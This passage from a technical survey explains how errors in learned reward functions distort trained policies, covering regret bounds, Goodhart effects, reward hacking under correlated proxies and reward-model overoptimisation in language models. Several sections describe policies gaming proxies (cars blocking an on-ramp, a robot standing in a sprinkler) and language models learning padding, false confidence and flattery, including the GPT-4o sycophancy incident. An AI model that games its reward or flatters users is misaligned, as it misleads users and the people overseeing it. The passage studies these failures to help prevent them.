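These probabilities depend on the weights, because a route is more probable if it suits the patroller's apparent goals. The learner therefore alternates between estimating the routes and refitting the weights, so a wrong early guess about the patroller's goals can distort its estimate of where the patroller went. Sengadu Suresh and Doshi (2021), in *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise*, warn that such procedures are slow and can settle on a poor solution. Their robot learns to sort onions by watching a worker who is sometimes hidden from its camera. Their method adds up the probabilities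 of everything the worker might have done while hidden, allows for camera errors, and searches directly for the most probable weights. It was faster and more accurate than the alternating procedure, but it requires knowing how often the camera mistakes one thing for another.

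## How does an error in a learned reward change the policy?

The errors described so far all end up in the learned reward function, and an optimizer then searches for the policy with the highest return under it. The harm depends on which policy it finds. Small errors everywhere do limited damage, but one large error in a state that rarely appears in the data can make the policy useless.

### Errors that are small everywhere

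Suppose the learned reward R̂(s, a) is within e of the true reward R(s, a) for every state and action. Replacing one with the other then changes the return of any policy by at most

e + γe + γ²e + … = e / (1 − γ)

This is one part of a standard result, the simulation lemma, for which Stanford's *CS234 ProblemSession1 Solutions* cite Kearns and Singh (2002). Let π* be the truly best policy, π̂ the best policy under the learned reward, and V̂ the return under the learned reward. The regret of π̂ is the sum of three differences:

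V(π*) − V(π̂) = [V(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π*) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)]

The first and last terms are each at most e/(1 − γ). The middle term can't be positive, because π̂ has the highest return under the learned reward. The regret is therefore at most 2e/(1 − γ).

With a discount factor of 0.99, 1/(1 − γ) is 100. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and e is 0.01, the best possible return is at most 100 and the regret is at most 2 × 0.01 × 100 = 2. The factor of 2 is necessary, as an example shows. A policy can stay in one of two places, where the true rewards are 0.51 and 0.49 per step, but the learned reward is 0.50 for both. Staying in the second place is therefore optimal under the learned reward, but it loses 0.02 per step, which adds up to a discounted loss of 2.

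When the reward is a weighted sum of scores on several values, an error in the grounding of one value is multiplied by that value's weight when it enters e. With weights of 2 and 1, and scores that are each accurate to within 0.05, these errors contribute at most 0.15 to e. Errors in the inferred weights can add to this, but they can also cancel the errors in the scores, as they did when the efficiency score included some credit for sustainability.

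The guarantee also depends on the search finding the best policy for the learned reward. Many algorithms instead estimate the value of each state, meaning the return from there onwards, and choose actions by those estimates. According to *Upper bounds on policy loss*, if the estimates are within α of the true values, the regret is at most 2γα/(1 − γ). This bound is much weaker than the one for reward errors. At a discount factor γ of 0.99, an error of 1 percent of the reward range lowers the return by at most 2 percent of its possible range. For an error of 1 percent of the value range, the bound exceeds the whole range, so it does not rule out losing everything.

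### Errors that are small on average

Nobody can check a learned reward everywhere. A test measures the average error over the data,

ε = Σ d(s, a) |R̂(s, a) − R(s, a)|

where d(s, a) is the share of the data with state s and action a. The policy may visit these states in quite different proportions. Its occupancy measure μ(s, a) is the share of its time that it spends on each state and action, with later steps discounted. A policy's return is its average reward under μ, divided by 1 − γ, so the learned reward misstates the return by at most

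Σ μ|R̂ − R| / (1 − γ) = Σ d · (μ/d) · |R̂ − R| / (1 − γ) ≤ Cε / (1 − γ)

Here C is the largest value of the ratio μ/d for either π* or π̂. The three differences then give a regret of at most 2Cε/(1 − γ). If either policy spends half its time in a state that makes up 5 percent of the data, C is at least 10. If either visits a state that is absent from the data, C is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

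The following example has one wrong score, in a rare state X.

| | Share of the data | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best state | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Other states | 49.9% | 0 | 0 |
| State X | 0.1% | 0 | 1.2 |

Suppose a learned reward function has an average error of only 0.0012 but greatly overestimates the reward in one rare state, X. A test set of 500 random examples has a 61 percent chance of not including X. If a policy can stay in any state, staying in X has a learned return of 120, compared with 100 for staying in the state that is truly best. The optimised policy therefore stays in X, where its true return is 0, and gets none of the available reward.

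Here C is 1,000, so the bound on regret is 240, which is correct but useless because no policy can lose more than 100. Leaving out C would wrongly give a bound of 0.24.

A small change in the error can make the regret jump. If the learned reward for X were 0.9, the average error would be 0.0009, hardly any smaller, but the regret would be zero. The regret also depends on how long the policy can stay in X. If the policy had to spend every second step in the best state, it would still visit X, because the average learned reward would be 1.1, but it would lose only about half of the true return. If each visit to X required two steps in worthless states, the policy would not go there.

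### Why optimisation finds the overestimates

A policy optimised for a learned reward goes where the learned reward is high, which may be because the true reward is high or because the error is. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, analysed this effect for estimates of the value of actions. Suppose n actions are equally good, and each estimate has an independent random error between −b and b. The errors average zero, but the highest estimate is too high by an average of

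b(n − 1)/(n + 1)

This is a third of b with two actions, and 98 percent of b with a hundred.

Overestimating equally good options does no harm in a single choice, but when the options differ, errors can make the learner pick an inferior one. Suppose one option is truly worth 1 and the others 0.5, and each learned score is off by a random amount of up to 0.6. With one inferior option, the learner picks wrongly 17 percent of the time. With 99 inferior options, it picks wrongly 57 percent of the time, even though each score is just as accurate. A policy that plans over many steps chooses among an enormous number of options.

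The effect of optimising a learned reward also depends on the distribution of its errors. If true rewards and errors both follow normal distributions with the same spread, an option that scores 6 above the mean has an expected true reward 3 above the mean, so choosing options with higher scores continues to increase the expected true reward. If very large errors are more common than very large true rewards, an extreme score nearly always results from an extreme error. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a result of this kind, in which heavier-tailed errors make further optimisation first useless and then harmful.

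Underestimates usually do less damage. If the learned reward for an ordinary state is too low, the policy avoids a state it would not have visited anyway. The error matters only when it affects a state that the best policy needs, and then the learned policy takes the next best option. If X were truly worth 1.2 and had a learned reward of 0, the policy would stay in the state worth 1 and lose 20 instead of 100.

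But an underestimate can be harder to discover. Jiang (2018), in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with an Imperfect Model*, describes a grid where a row of obstacles has a single gate with a reward behind it. The agent's model is correct except that it shows the gate as another obstacle. This mistake makes the model useless, because the agent still has to try the obstacles one by one to find the gate. Jiang proves the result for errors about where actions lead, and notes that the analysis extends to rewards.

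It helps if the model always predicts at least as much reward as the best policy can achieve, and would still do so after any of its errors were corrected. The number of trials the agent needs then depends on the number of errors instead of the number of states, because the agent goes where the model overestimates reward and discovers the mistake. This requires feedback on what really happens. A policy trained only on a learned reward also goes where reward is overestimated, but without that feedback, the error isn't corrected.

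### Goodhart's law as geometry

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In reinforcement learning, the term describes what happens when a policy is trained on an imperfect reward and its true return rises at first, then falls. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman et al., 2024) explains the turning point geometrically.

Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are its occupancy measure. The points for all possible policies form a convex shape with flat sides, and each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy. A policy's return is the sum of its coordinates weighted by the rewards, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in this space, and optimising it means moving as far as possible in that direction. Training usually follows a path close to the steepest one, which runs straight until it reaches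 a side of the shape, then continues along that side and changes direction again at the next.

If the angle between the true and the learned reward is less than 90 degrees, the true return always rises until the path first hits a side. After that, the path can only go in directions that don't cross the side, and some of these lower the true return while still raising the learned one.

In the rare-state example, suppose a policy can divide its time freely among the best state, X and a third state worth 0, and starts with all its time in the third. If the policy changes in the direction that raises learned reward fastest, each state's share of time changes in proportion to how far its learned reward is above or below the average of the three, which is 0.73. X therefore gains 7 percentage points for every 4 that the best state gains. By the time the policy has left the third state entirely,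 it spends 36 percent of its time in the best state and 64 percent in X, and its true reward per step has risen from 0 to 0.36. After that, the policy can raise its learned reward only by moving time from the best state to X, so its true reward falls back to 0.

Karwowski and colleagues also prove that the learned return rises more slowly each time the path changes direction. The path therefore gets closer to perpendicular to the learned reward, which makes it easier for the path to go against the true reward. This is why more optimisation makes a fall in the true return more likely.

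Their early-stopping rule requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the two reward functions. If the path makes an angle φ with the learned reward, it could make an angle of up to φ + θ with the true one. The true return is certain to rise only while this sum is below 90 degrees, or equivalently while cos φ > sin θ. The rule therefore stops training when the learned return rises, per unit of distance, at less than sin θ times its steepest possible rate. In the example, θ is 69 degrees and sin θ is 0.93. The learned return rises at the full rate along the first stretch and at only 0.16 of that rate along the second, so the rule stops training at the turning point. The policy's true return is then 0.36, while a policy that stayed in the best state would get 1.

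To find out how common the effect is, the researchers generated grids, trees and random decision problems with up to 512 states. For each true reward function, they made ten imperfect ones by blending it with another random function in different proportions. They optimised each imperfect function to different degrees. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments. This figure includes any fall, however small, and comes from random reward functions, so it doesn't show how often functions learned from people would have the same problem.

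The stopping rule prevented every fall, but Karwowski and colleagues report average losses of 10 to 44 percent of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment. The rule stops as soon as continuing would lower the reward under even one reward function within the angle θ, even if it would raise the reward under almost all the others. It also fails if the true angle is larger than θ, and in practice someone has to estimate θ from the quality of the data or from expert judgments.

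### Correlated proxies

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) call a reward function a proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy visits. The base policy could be the way people drive now. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true return than the base policy.

Without the correlation, the definition would let anyone "hack" a reward function that had nothing to do with the goal. Without the comparison to the base policy, it would count every policy that fell slightly short of the best as hacking. In one of their simulations, a few automated cars influence the traffic on a motorway. Average speed is a good proxy for short journeys as long as the cars drive normally. But cars trained to maximise it block the on-ramp, so traffic on the motorway moves fast while the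 cars behind them wait indefinitely.

The theory limits how much of an improvement in the proxy can be false. Let J and Ĵ be the average reward per step under the true reward and the proxy, let σ and σ̂ be the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy π₀, and let μ₀ be its occupancy measure. Then

(J(π) − J(π₀))/σ ≥ (1/r) · [(Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(π₀))/σ̂ − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

where χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the policy's visits differ from those of the base policy:

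χ² = Σ μ(s, a)²/μ₀(s, a) − 1

The proof splits the proxy, measured in standard deviations, into r times the true reward and an unrelated remainder. A new policy can gain from the remainder only by changing how often it visits each state, and that gain is at most √((1 − r²)χ²). Any larger gain in the proxy must come partly from the true reward.

If the base policy visits states in the same proportions as the data in the rare-state example, the correlation between the two rewards is 0.997, but the proxy is still hackable.

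| | Gain in proxy | Penalty | Guaranteed true gain | Actual true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the best state | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 1 |
| Stay in X | 1.40 | 2.40 | −1.00 | −1 |

All gains are in standard deviations. A policy that maximises the proxy stays in X, while one that maximises the proxy minus the penalty stays in the best state.

Developers of language models penalise distance from a base policy, but they usually measure it with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which grows only with the logarithm of the ratio μ/μ₀. In the example, staying in the best state gives a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.7 and a χ² of 1, while staying in X gives 6.9 and 999. If X were a thousand times rarer, the Kullback-Leibler divergence for staying there would double, while χ² would reach about a million. The chi-squared penalty is therefore much better at keeping a policy out of states where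 the proxy is untested.

The usual penalty also compares the actions that two policies take in each state, not the states they reach. Small differences in actions can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy gives too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step leaves the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can guarantee an improvement in general.

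They estimate the ratio μ/μ₀ by training a second network to distinguish the two policies' visits, and they subtract a penalty from the reward where the ratio is high. The table gives the median true reward over five runs in four simulations. Two are the traffic and diabetes simulations. The third is a pandemic in which the proxy leaves out the political harm from restrictions, and the fourth is a garden in which a robot can stand in a sprinkler that makes all the tomatoes look watered.

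| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Diabetes (thousands) | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy without a penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Proxy with a Kullback-Leibler penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Proxy with a chi-squared penalty on visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

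The penalty on visits achieved about 85 percent of the improvement from training on the true reward in the traffic and diabetes simulations, but only 11 percent in the pandemic simulation. In a fifth test, which used a language model, penalties on actions and on visits are the same.

The proxies in these four simulations were handwritten, although the theory also covers learned ones. For each method, the researchers tried several penalty strengths and reported the one that achieved the highest true reward. Nobody could make that selection when the true reward is unknown.

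### Preparing for the worst case

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, make that last objection and propose a different objective. They consider every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy under the base policy, and look for the policy that does best under the least favourable one. If p is the policy's gain in the proxy in standard deviations, its true gain in the worst case is

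rp − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − p²)

This is the exact worst case, so it is never lower than the earlier bound. In the example, it guarantees a gain of 0.99 instead of 0.92 for staying in the best state. For staying in X, it gives −1.00, because the example's true reward is almost exactly the worst one possible.

Neither formula covers states that the base policy never visits, where the true reward could be arbitrarily bad. Liu and colleagues found that policies trained with the earlier method still visited such states because the network that estimates the ratio was undertrained. Training it longer greatly reduced these visits and improved worst-case performance, even with the earlier objective.

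A second version of their method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with no negative weights, the same form as a combined reward based on a grounding function. This assumption excludes far-fetched reward functions. The method also produces the weights under which the policy would do worst, so a designer can see which features the policy neglects. The method's advantage shrank when the true reward included features outside the known set.

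Both versions had better worst-case returns than the earlier method and similar true returns. In the traffic and pandemic simulations, the researchers also drew 1,000 possible sets of weights at each of several correlations. The first version had the highest average reward and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations. The researchers chose the r with the best worst-case return, which did not require knowing the true reward, but the chosen values ranged from 0.3 to 0.9 across the simulations. A worst case computed for the wrong r may be a poor measure of the real risk.

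### Rewards that cannot train a second policy

Many systems learn the reward and the policy together. The policy produces behaviour, people or programs compare samples of it, the system updates the reward function from those comparisons, and the policy trains further. If the policy then does the task, the reward function seems to be right. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested this by freezing the learned reward and using it to train a new policy from scratch. They call it a relearning failure when the new policy does badly.

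One test used HalfCheetah, the simulated running animal, with 2,000 comparisons made by a program. The researchers varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of comparisons, so that its total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps. More training improved the original policy but made the new policies worse. With 8 million steps, most of the comparisons were between good runs, and few showed the transition from bad running to good. The researchers suspect that the reward function became accurate only for skilled running, so it was little help to new policies, which start with random movements. In terms of the earlier bound, C was small for the original policy and large for the new ones.

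Their second test shows the overestimates directly. The agent earns rewards for staying in the inside half of a 20-by-20 grid, which a narrow gap connects to the outside half. The original policies mostly stayed inside, so the comparisons included little data from the outside. A single network often gave some outside cells a higher reward than any inside cell. Some new policies did much better than the original ones, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero.

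When the researchers averaged five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the original. The original policies performed about the same with one network or five, so the difference could not be seen in their performance. Averaging works because the networks make different mistakes. If the errors in 200 outside cells were independent and normally distributed, the largest would average about 2.7 times a single network's standard deviation with one network and 1.2 times with five.

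The effect of longer training did not appear in a small grid with a single goal. McKinney and colleagues warn that what helped in these simple tasks may not help in larger ones.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) ran the same kind of check on reward functions corrected with feedback. New policies trained on these functions were near-optimal in the traffic, pandemic and diabetes simulations. But in the diabetes simulation, performance got worse when the new policy trained for much longer than the policy used during the correction. So a reward function that passes a relearning test can still fail under more optimisation.

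### When errors do no harm

An error of any size is harmless if it doesn't change the ranking of the policies that a machine can follow. Examples include scaling, potential shaping, and a wrong score for a state that no policy can reach. If only the final policy matters, the best policy just has to remain first in the ranking. The basic guarantee ensures this when the best policy beats every other deterministic policy by more than 2e/(1 − γ).

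*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a small grid where the goal appears in one of two corners. The learned reward differed greatly from the true one, yet policies trained on either had almost identical returns. This was partly luck, because if the grid had contained an object that destroyed the goal, the learned reward would have encouraged the agent to go to that object.

Errors can also be harmless because the policy never reaches them. Offline methods, for example, keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour, and gradual training has a similar effect for a while. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses policy gradient, a common method that adjusts an existing policy's probabilities step by step. In the simplest case, the pull towards an option is its current probability times how far its reward exceeds the policy's average.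 If a policy starts with the proportions in the rare-state example, the pull towards the best state is more than 350 times the pull towards X.

This protection is temporary, because X still has the highest learned reward and training would lead to it if continued long enough. Shang and colleagues' guarantee requires the options with wrong rewards to be improbable at the start, and the probability it allows shrinks exponentially with the length of training. They also show that an error can speed up progress if it makes the reward too low for a mediocre option, because training can stall around such an option when it is more probable than the best one.

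A weak optimiser may never reach the states where a reward function is badly wrong, while a strong one does. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a version of this for objectives that depend only on outcomes. The proof assumes that random behaviour is fairly safe, as when an untrained robot falls over, but that an expert optimiser with an arbitrary objective would almost always produce a worthless outcome. Under these assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Limiting the agent's abilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results, even with the same errors in its objective.

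## What do errors in learned rewards do to language models?

When the policy is a language model, the state is a prompt and the action is a whole answer. People can judge only a tiny share of the possible answers, so the learned reward must score many unlike any in its data. Training then makes the model give the highest-scoring answers more often. The bounds from the previous section still apply, but for language models, researchers have also tested large systems, and one developer has described a failure that reached the public.

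### How a reward model trains a language model

A reward model is a learned reward function for text. Developers usually make one from an existing language model by replacing the last layer, which predicts the next word, with a layer that outputs a single number, the score r(x, y) for an answer y to a prompt x. The reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, with the Bradley-Terry loss that other preference learners use.

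The developer then trains the language model π to earn high scores without moving far from the starting model π₀. The quantity to maximise is

average of r(x, y) − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty helps the model keep its existing abilities, and it discourages answers far from those the reward model has learned to judge. The economist Joshua Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives the standard solution:

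π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. If one answer scores a point higher than another, training with λ = 0.5 multiplies its relative probability by about 7. With λ = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000.

No computer can list every possible answer, so training only approaches this policy. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO sample answers, score them and adjust their probabilities. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the probabilities using pairs of answers, without numerical scores. Best-of-n sampling leaves the language model unchanged, draws n answers and returns the highest-scoring one. Researchers usually give its divergence from the starting model as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 for 16 answers and 8.0 for 8,192.

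### How a predictive score can lower quality

Gans splits a learned score into a true part and a spurious part:

r(x, y) = αq(x, y) + (1 − α)s(x, y)

Here q is the probability that the answer is acceptable, s is a feature that the preference data happen to reward, and α measures how much of the score is true. In his example, α is 0.6 and the language model can give three answers.

| | Starting probability | Acceptability q | Spurious feature s | Learned score r |
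|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Answer 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Answer 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The score looks accurate on answers from the starting model. Its correlation with acceptability is 0.88, and it correctly ranks 92 percent of the pairs in which the two answers differ. But the rare third answer is the worst of the three and has the highest score. Gans shows that as the penalty approaches zero, the trained model comes to give only that answer, and acceptability falls from 0.743 to 0.4. His formula also gives the intermediate results.

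| Penalty λ | Share of answer 3 | Average learned score | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.03 | 7% | 0.620 | 0.861 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| 0.002 | 99.9% | 0.640 | 0.401 |

At first, training mostly replaces answer 2 with answer 1, because their scores differ by 0.14. Answers 3 and 1 differ by only 0.02, which has little effect until λ is about that small. The learned score rises with each row of the table, so a developer watching only that score would see steady progress.

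If the spurious feature s were unrelated to q among the starting model's answers, it would weaken the improvement but never reverse it, because training would still favour acceptable answers on average. The harm in the example comes from one answer with a very high s and a low q.

### How far can optimisation go?

Gao, Schulman and Hilton found the same rise and fall in real language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They let a large "gold" reward model stand in for people, trained smaller reward models on its judgments, and optimised against the smaller ones. Overoptimisation is the point at which the learned score keeps rising while the gold score stalls or falls. If d is the square root of the divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold score under best-of-n sampling followed

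gain = d(α − βd)

where α and β are fitted constants, and this α has nothing to do with the one in Gans's example. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and is back to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that overoptimisation in the study changed smoothly with reward model size and depended only weakly on policy size, though the study included only two policy sizes. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that later work also found overoptimisation in DPO and in methods that only select among answers, sometimes before the first pass through the training data was complete.

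The 2022 study did not find a clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They model the true rewards of answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K, no policy can gain more than

σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

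on average, where p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning is that M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant. A policy can't do better than to pick the best of those, and the best of N normal draws is on average at most √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean. The limit on K works in much the same way, since a divergence of K allows a choice among roughly e^K samples.

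Extra data therefore raises the ceiling surprisingly little. If p is 1, the ceiling is 3.8 standard deviations with 600 comparisons and 5.2 with 300,000. As a rule of thumb, the penalty should also let the divergence grow to about log(pM), because a larger divergence adds risk but no improvement that the data can support.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs, and trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on them. They then selected among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. With noise-free labels, a curve in √log M explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the peak gold score. For the smallest reward model, a curve in log M fitted almost equally well (99.0 against 99.2 percent), so it is less certain that growth follows the square root than that it is slow. Growth was also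 slow with noisy labels, a third of which differed from the noise-free ones.

The experiments found each peak using the gold score, which a developer does not have. Nobody knows p for a real dataset either. Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, and they leave tests with human judges and with policy training to future work.

### Does a more accurate reward model train a better language model?

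Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of answers with known labels. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) introduced *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark with 1,865 prompts. Most prompts offer one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25 percent. They also used each of 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers to questions in mathematics, coding, general knowledge and other subjects. The correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the chosen answers was 0.87.

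Benchmark scores were much less useful for predicting the results of training. The team used 17 reward models to train the same language model with PPO. Before training, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models with very low benchmark scores led to worse results than the rest, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 all brought the language model to a similar level, near the 60.3 that a comparable model reached with DPO. Some reward models with top benchmark scores hardly helped. These came from a different starting model than the language model did, or had learned from different prompts than those used in PPO.

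*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason why selecting and training differ. Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores, so no reward model can do better than one that ranks every pair correctly. Policy gradient also uses the size of the gaps between scores. Suppose the policy gives two answers with equal probability. If they score 1 and 0, the gradient towards the better answer is its probability times the amount by which its score exceeds the average, or 0.25. If they score 0.51 and 0.49, the order is the same but the gradient is 0.005.

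The relevant quantity is the variance of the scores over answers the policy is likely to give. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to gain a fixed amount of reward grows at least in proportion to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles this minimum. Multiplying all the scores by a constant would also raise the variance, so they first put all reward models on the same scale. Variance also depends on the policy, since the same reward model may separate one language model's likely answers well but give nearly equal scores to another's.

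In their main experiment, the researchers used a separate reward model as the ground truth and a 2.8-billion-parameter language model as the policy. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from an existing dataset. A sixth ranked all answers in the same order as the ground truth, but the researchers had deliberately moved its scores closer together.

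| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained half on each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True ranking, scores squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| The true reward itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the squeezed model raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on one learned reward model even raised the true reward more than training on the true reward itself. Across the six models, the gain in true reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.40 with accuracy and 0.94 with the average of the two. The negative correlation is partly due to the squeezed model,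 which nobody would build in practice, and six models is a small sample.

These results concern speed. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned reward models and could fall. Training with the more accurate ones reached a given true reward with less divergence from the starting model. In a second experiment with four public reward models, one had the highest variance for every policy, and training with it raised its own score the most, but it was too inaccurate to raise the true reward the most. The best reward model also depended on the language model, which fits what Malik and colleagues saw.

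### When reasoning judges train worse writers

A generative reward model reads two answers and writes which is better, rather than giving a number, either straight away or after reasoning about them. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared the two kinds as judges of short stories. The gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter model that had learned from Reddit votes and agreed with 79 percent of held-out votes. Smaller judges learned from its labels on pairs of human-written stories. They then chose between pairs of newly written stories, and their choices were used to train language models with DPO.

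The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the direct judges did at every size, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Yet the gold judge rated the writers trained by direct judges higher in seven of eight matched settings. Their lead at the peak averaged 126 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 67 percent of comparisons. Between the peak and the end of training, writers trained by direct judges lost 60 points on average, while those trained by reasoning judges lost 130.

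Even among versions of the same judge, accuracy did not reliably predict how good a writer the judge would produce. The team saved a reasoning judge at several stages of its training and trained a writer with each version. The version with 79.2 percent accuracy produced a better writer than the later version with 82.3 percent.

These results do not establish that reasoning makes judges easier to fool, because the two kinds of judge also had different training methods. The gold judge was a direct judge from the same model family, so the direct judges may have shared more of its preferences. When a different model compared the best stories from two of the settings, it preferred those by writers trained with direct judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to settle the question. In one of these settings, 94 percent of the stories by the direct judge's writer began with the same line.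 The gold judge preferred this writer's stories, but the other model did so in only 17 of 40 comparisons.

Two other findings complicate the usual advice. First, a weaker penalty helped. DPO has a parameter that works like λ, and lowering it from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122. These runs were short, so under the strong penalty the writers' ratings may still have been rising when training ended. Second, more capable writers could peak earlier. Under a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter writer reached its best rating around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter one around step 320, while the two smallest were still near their best at the end, around step 460. The largest writer still had the highest peak, so Raychev and colleagues recommend considering judge size, writer size and training length together. Larger judges generally helped,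 even when they were bigger than the writer.

### Length, flattery and confidence

The spurious part of a real reward model's score often comes from a simple feature, such as length. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found that most of the increase in learned reward during training came from longer answers. A reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement over the starting model. Readers sometimes want more detail, so length is not entirely spurious, but a model that rewards length itself will also reward padding.

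Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* that reward models gave higher scores to answers that expressed high confidence, whether or not the answers were good, so a language model trained on those scores learns to sound confident.

Flattery is harder to deal with because it can come from the preferences of the people who compare answers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that an answer was more likely to win a comparison if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user to a correct one that did not. A reward model that learns this preference predicts the judgments correctly. The error is in assuming that people's choices show which answer serves them better, and more comparisons of the same kind would not correct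 it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it praised almost anything they wrote. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours.

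OpenAI says it trains such models on several reward signals at once, including signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The signals and their weights shape the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included changes meant to make better use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

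OpenAI judged that the changes together weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check, and that user feedback may have favoured agreeable answers. A model's reward for flattery can rise in this way even if each signal scores flattery the same as before. Suppose, as an invented example, that the main signal takes 0.2 points off a flattering answer and the thumbs signal adds 0.5. If the main signal has a weight of 1, flattery increases the total reward once the thumbs signal has a weight above 0.4.

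Before release, the update's results on the standard automated evaluations looked good, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone, but nobody identified flattery as such in the hands-on tests. OpenAI was researching sycophancy but did not test for it when deciding whether to release a model. It weighed the testers' concerns against the favourable results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

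The trial with users was a poor check on this error because it measured whether people liked the answers in the short term, which is close to what the new reward signal measured. Users who give flattery a thumbs-up will probably also respond well to a flattering model in a trial.

OpenAI confirmed that the new thumbs signal was part of the update, that the released model was more sycophantic, and that it had no release test for sycophancy. It is less certain about the cause, calling its explanation an early assessment and saying that the changes "may have" tipped the balance in combination. It did not publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from that signal. OpenAI also said that memory made the problem worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a general effect.

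### One set of features, different weights for each user

A single reward model also has to average over people who disagree. If 51 percent of users prefer one answer and 49 percent another, always giving the first leaves nearly half of them with the answer they like less. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, propose a model, developed at Google DeepMind, that learns features everyone shares and weights for each person:

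r_h(x, y) = w_h · φ(x, y)

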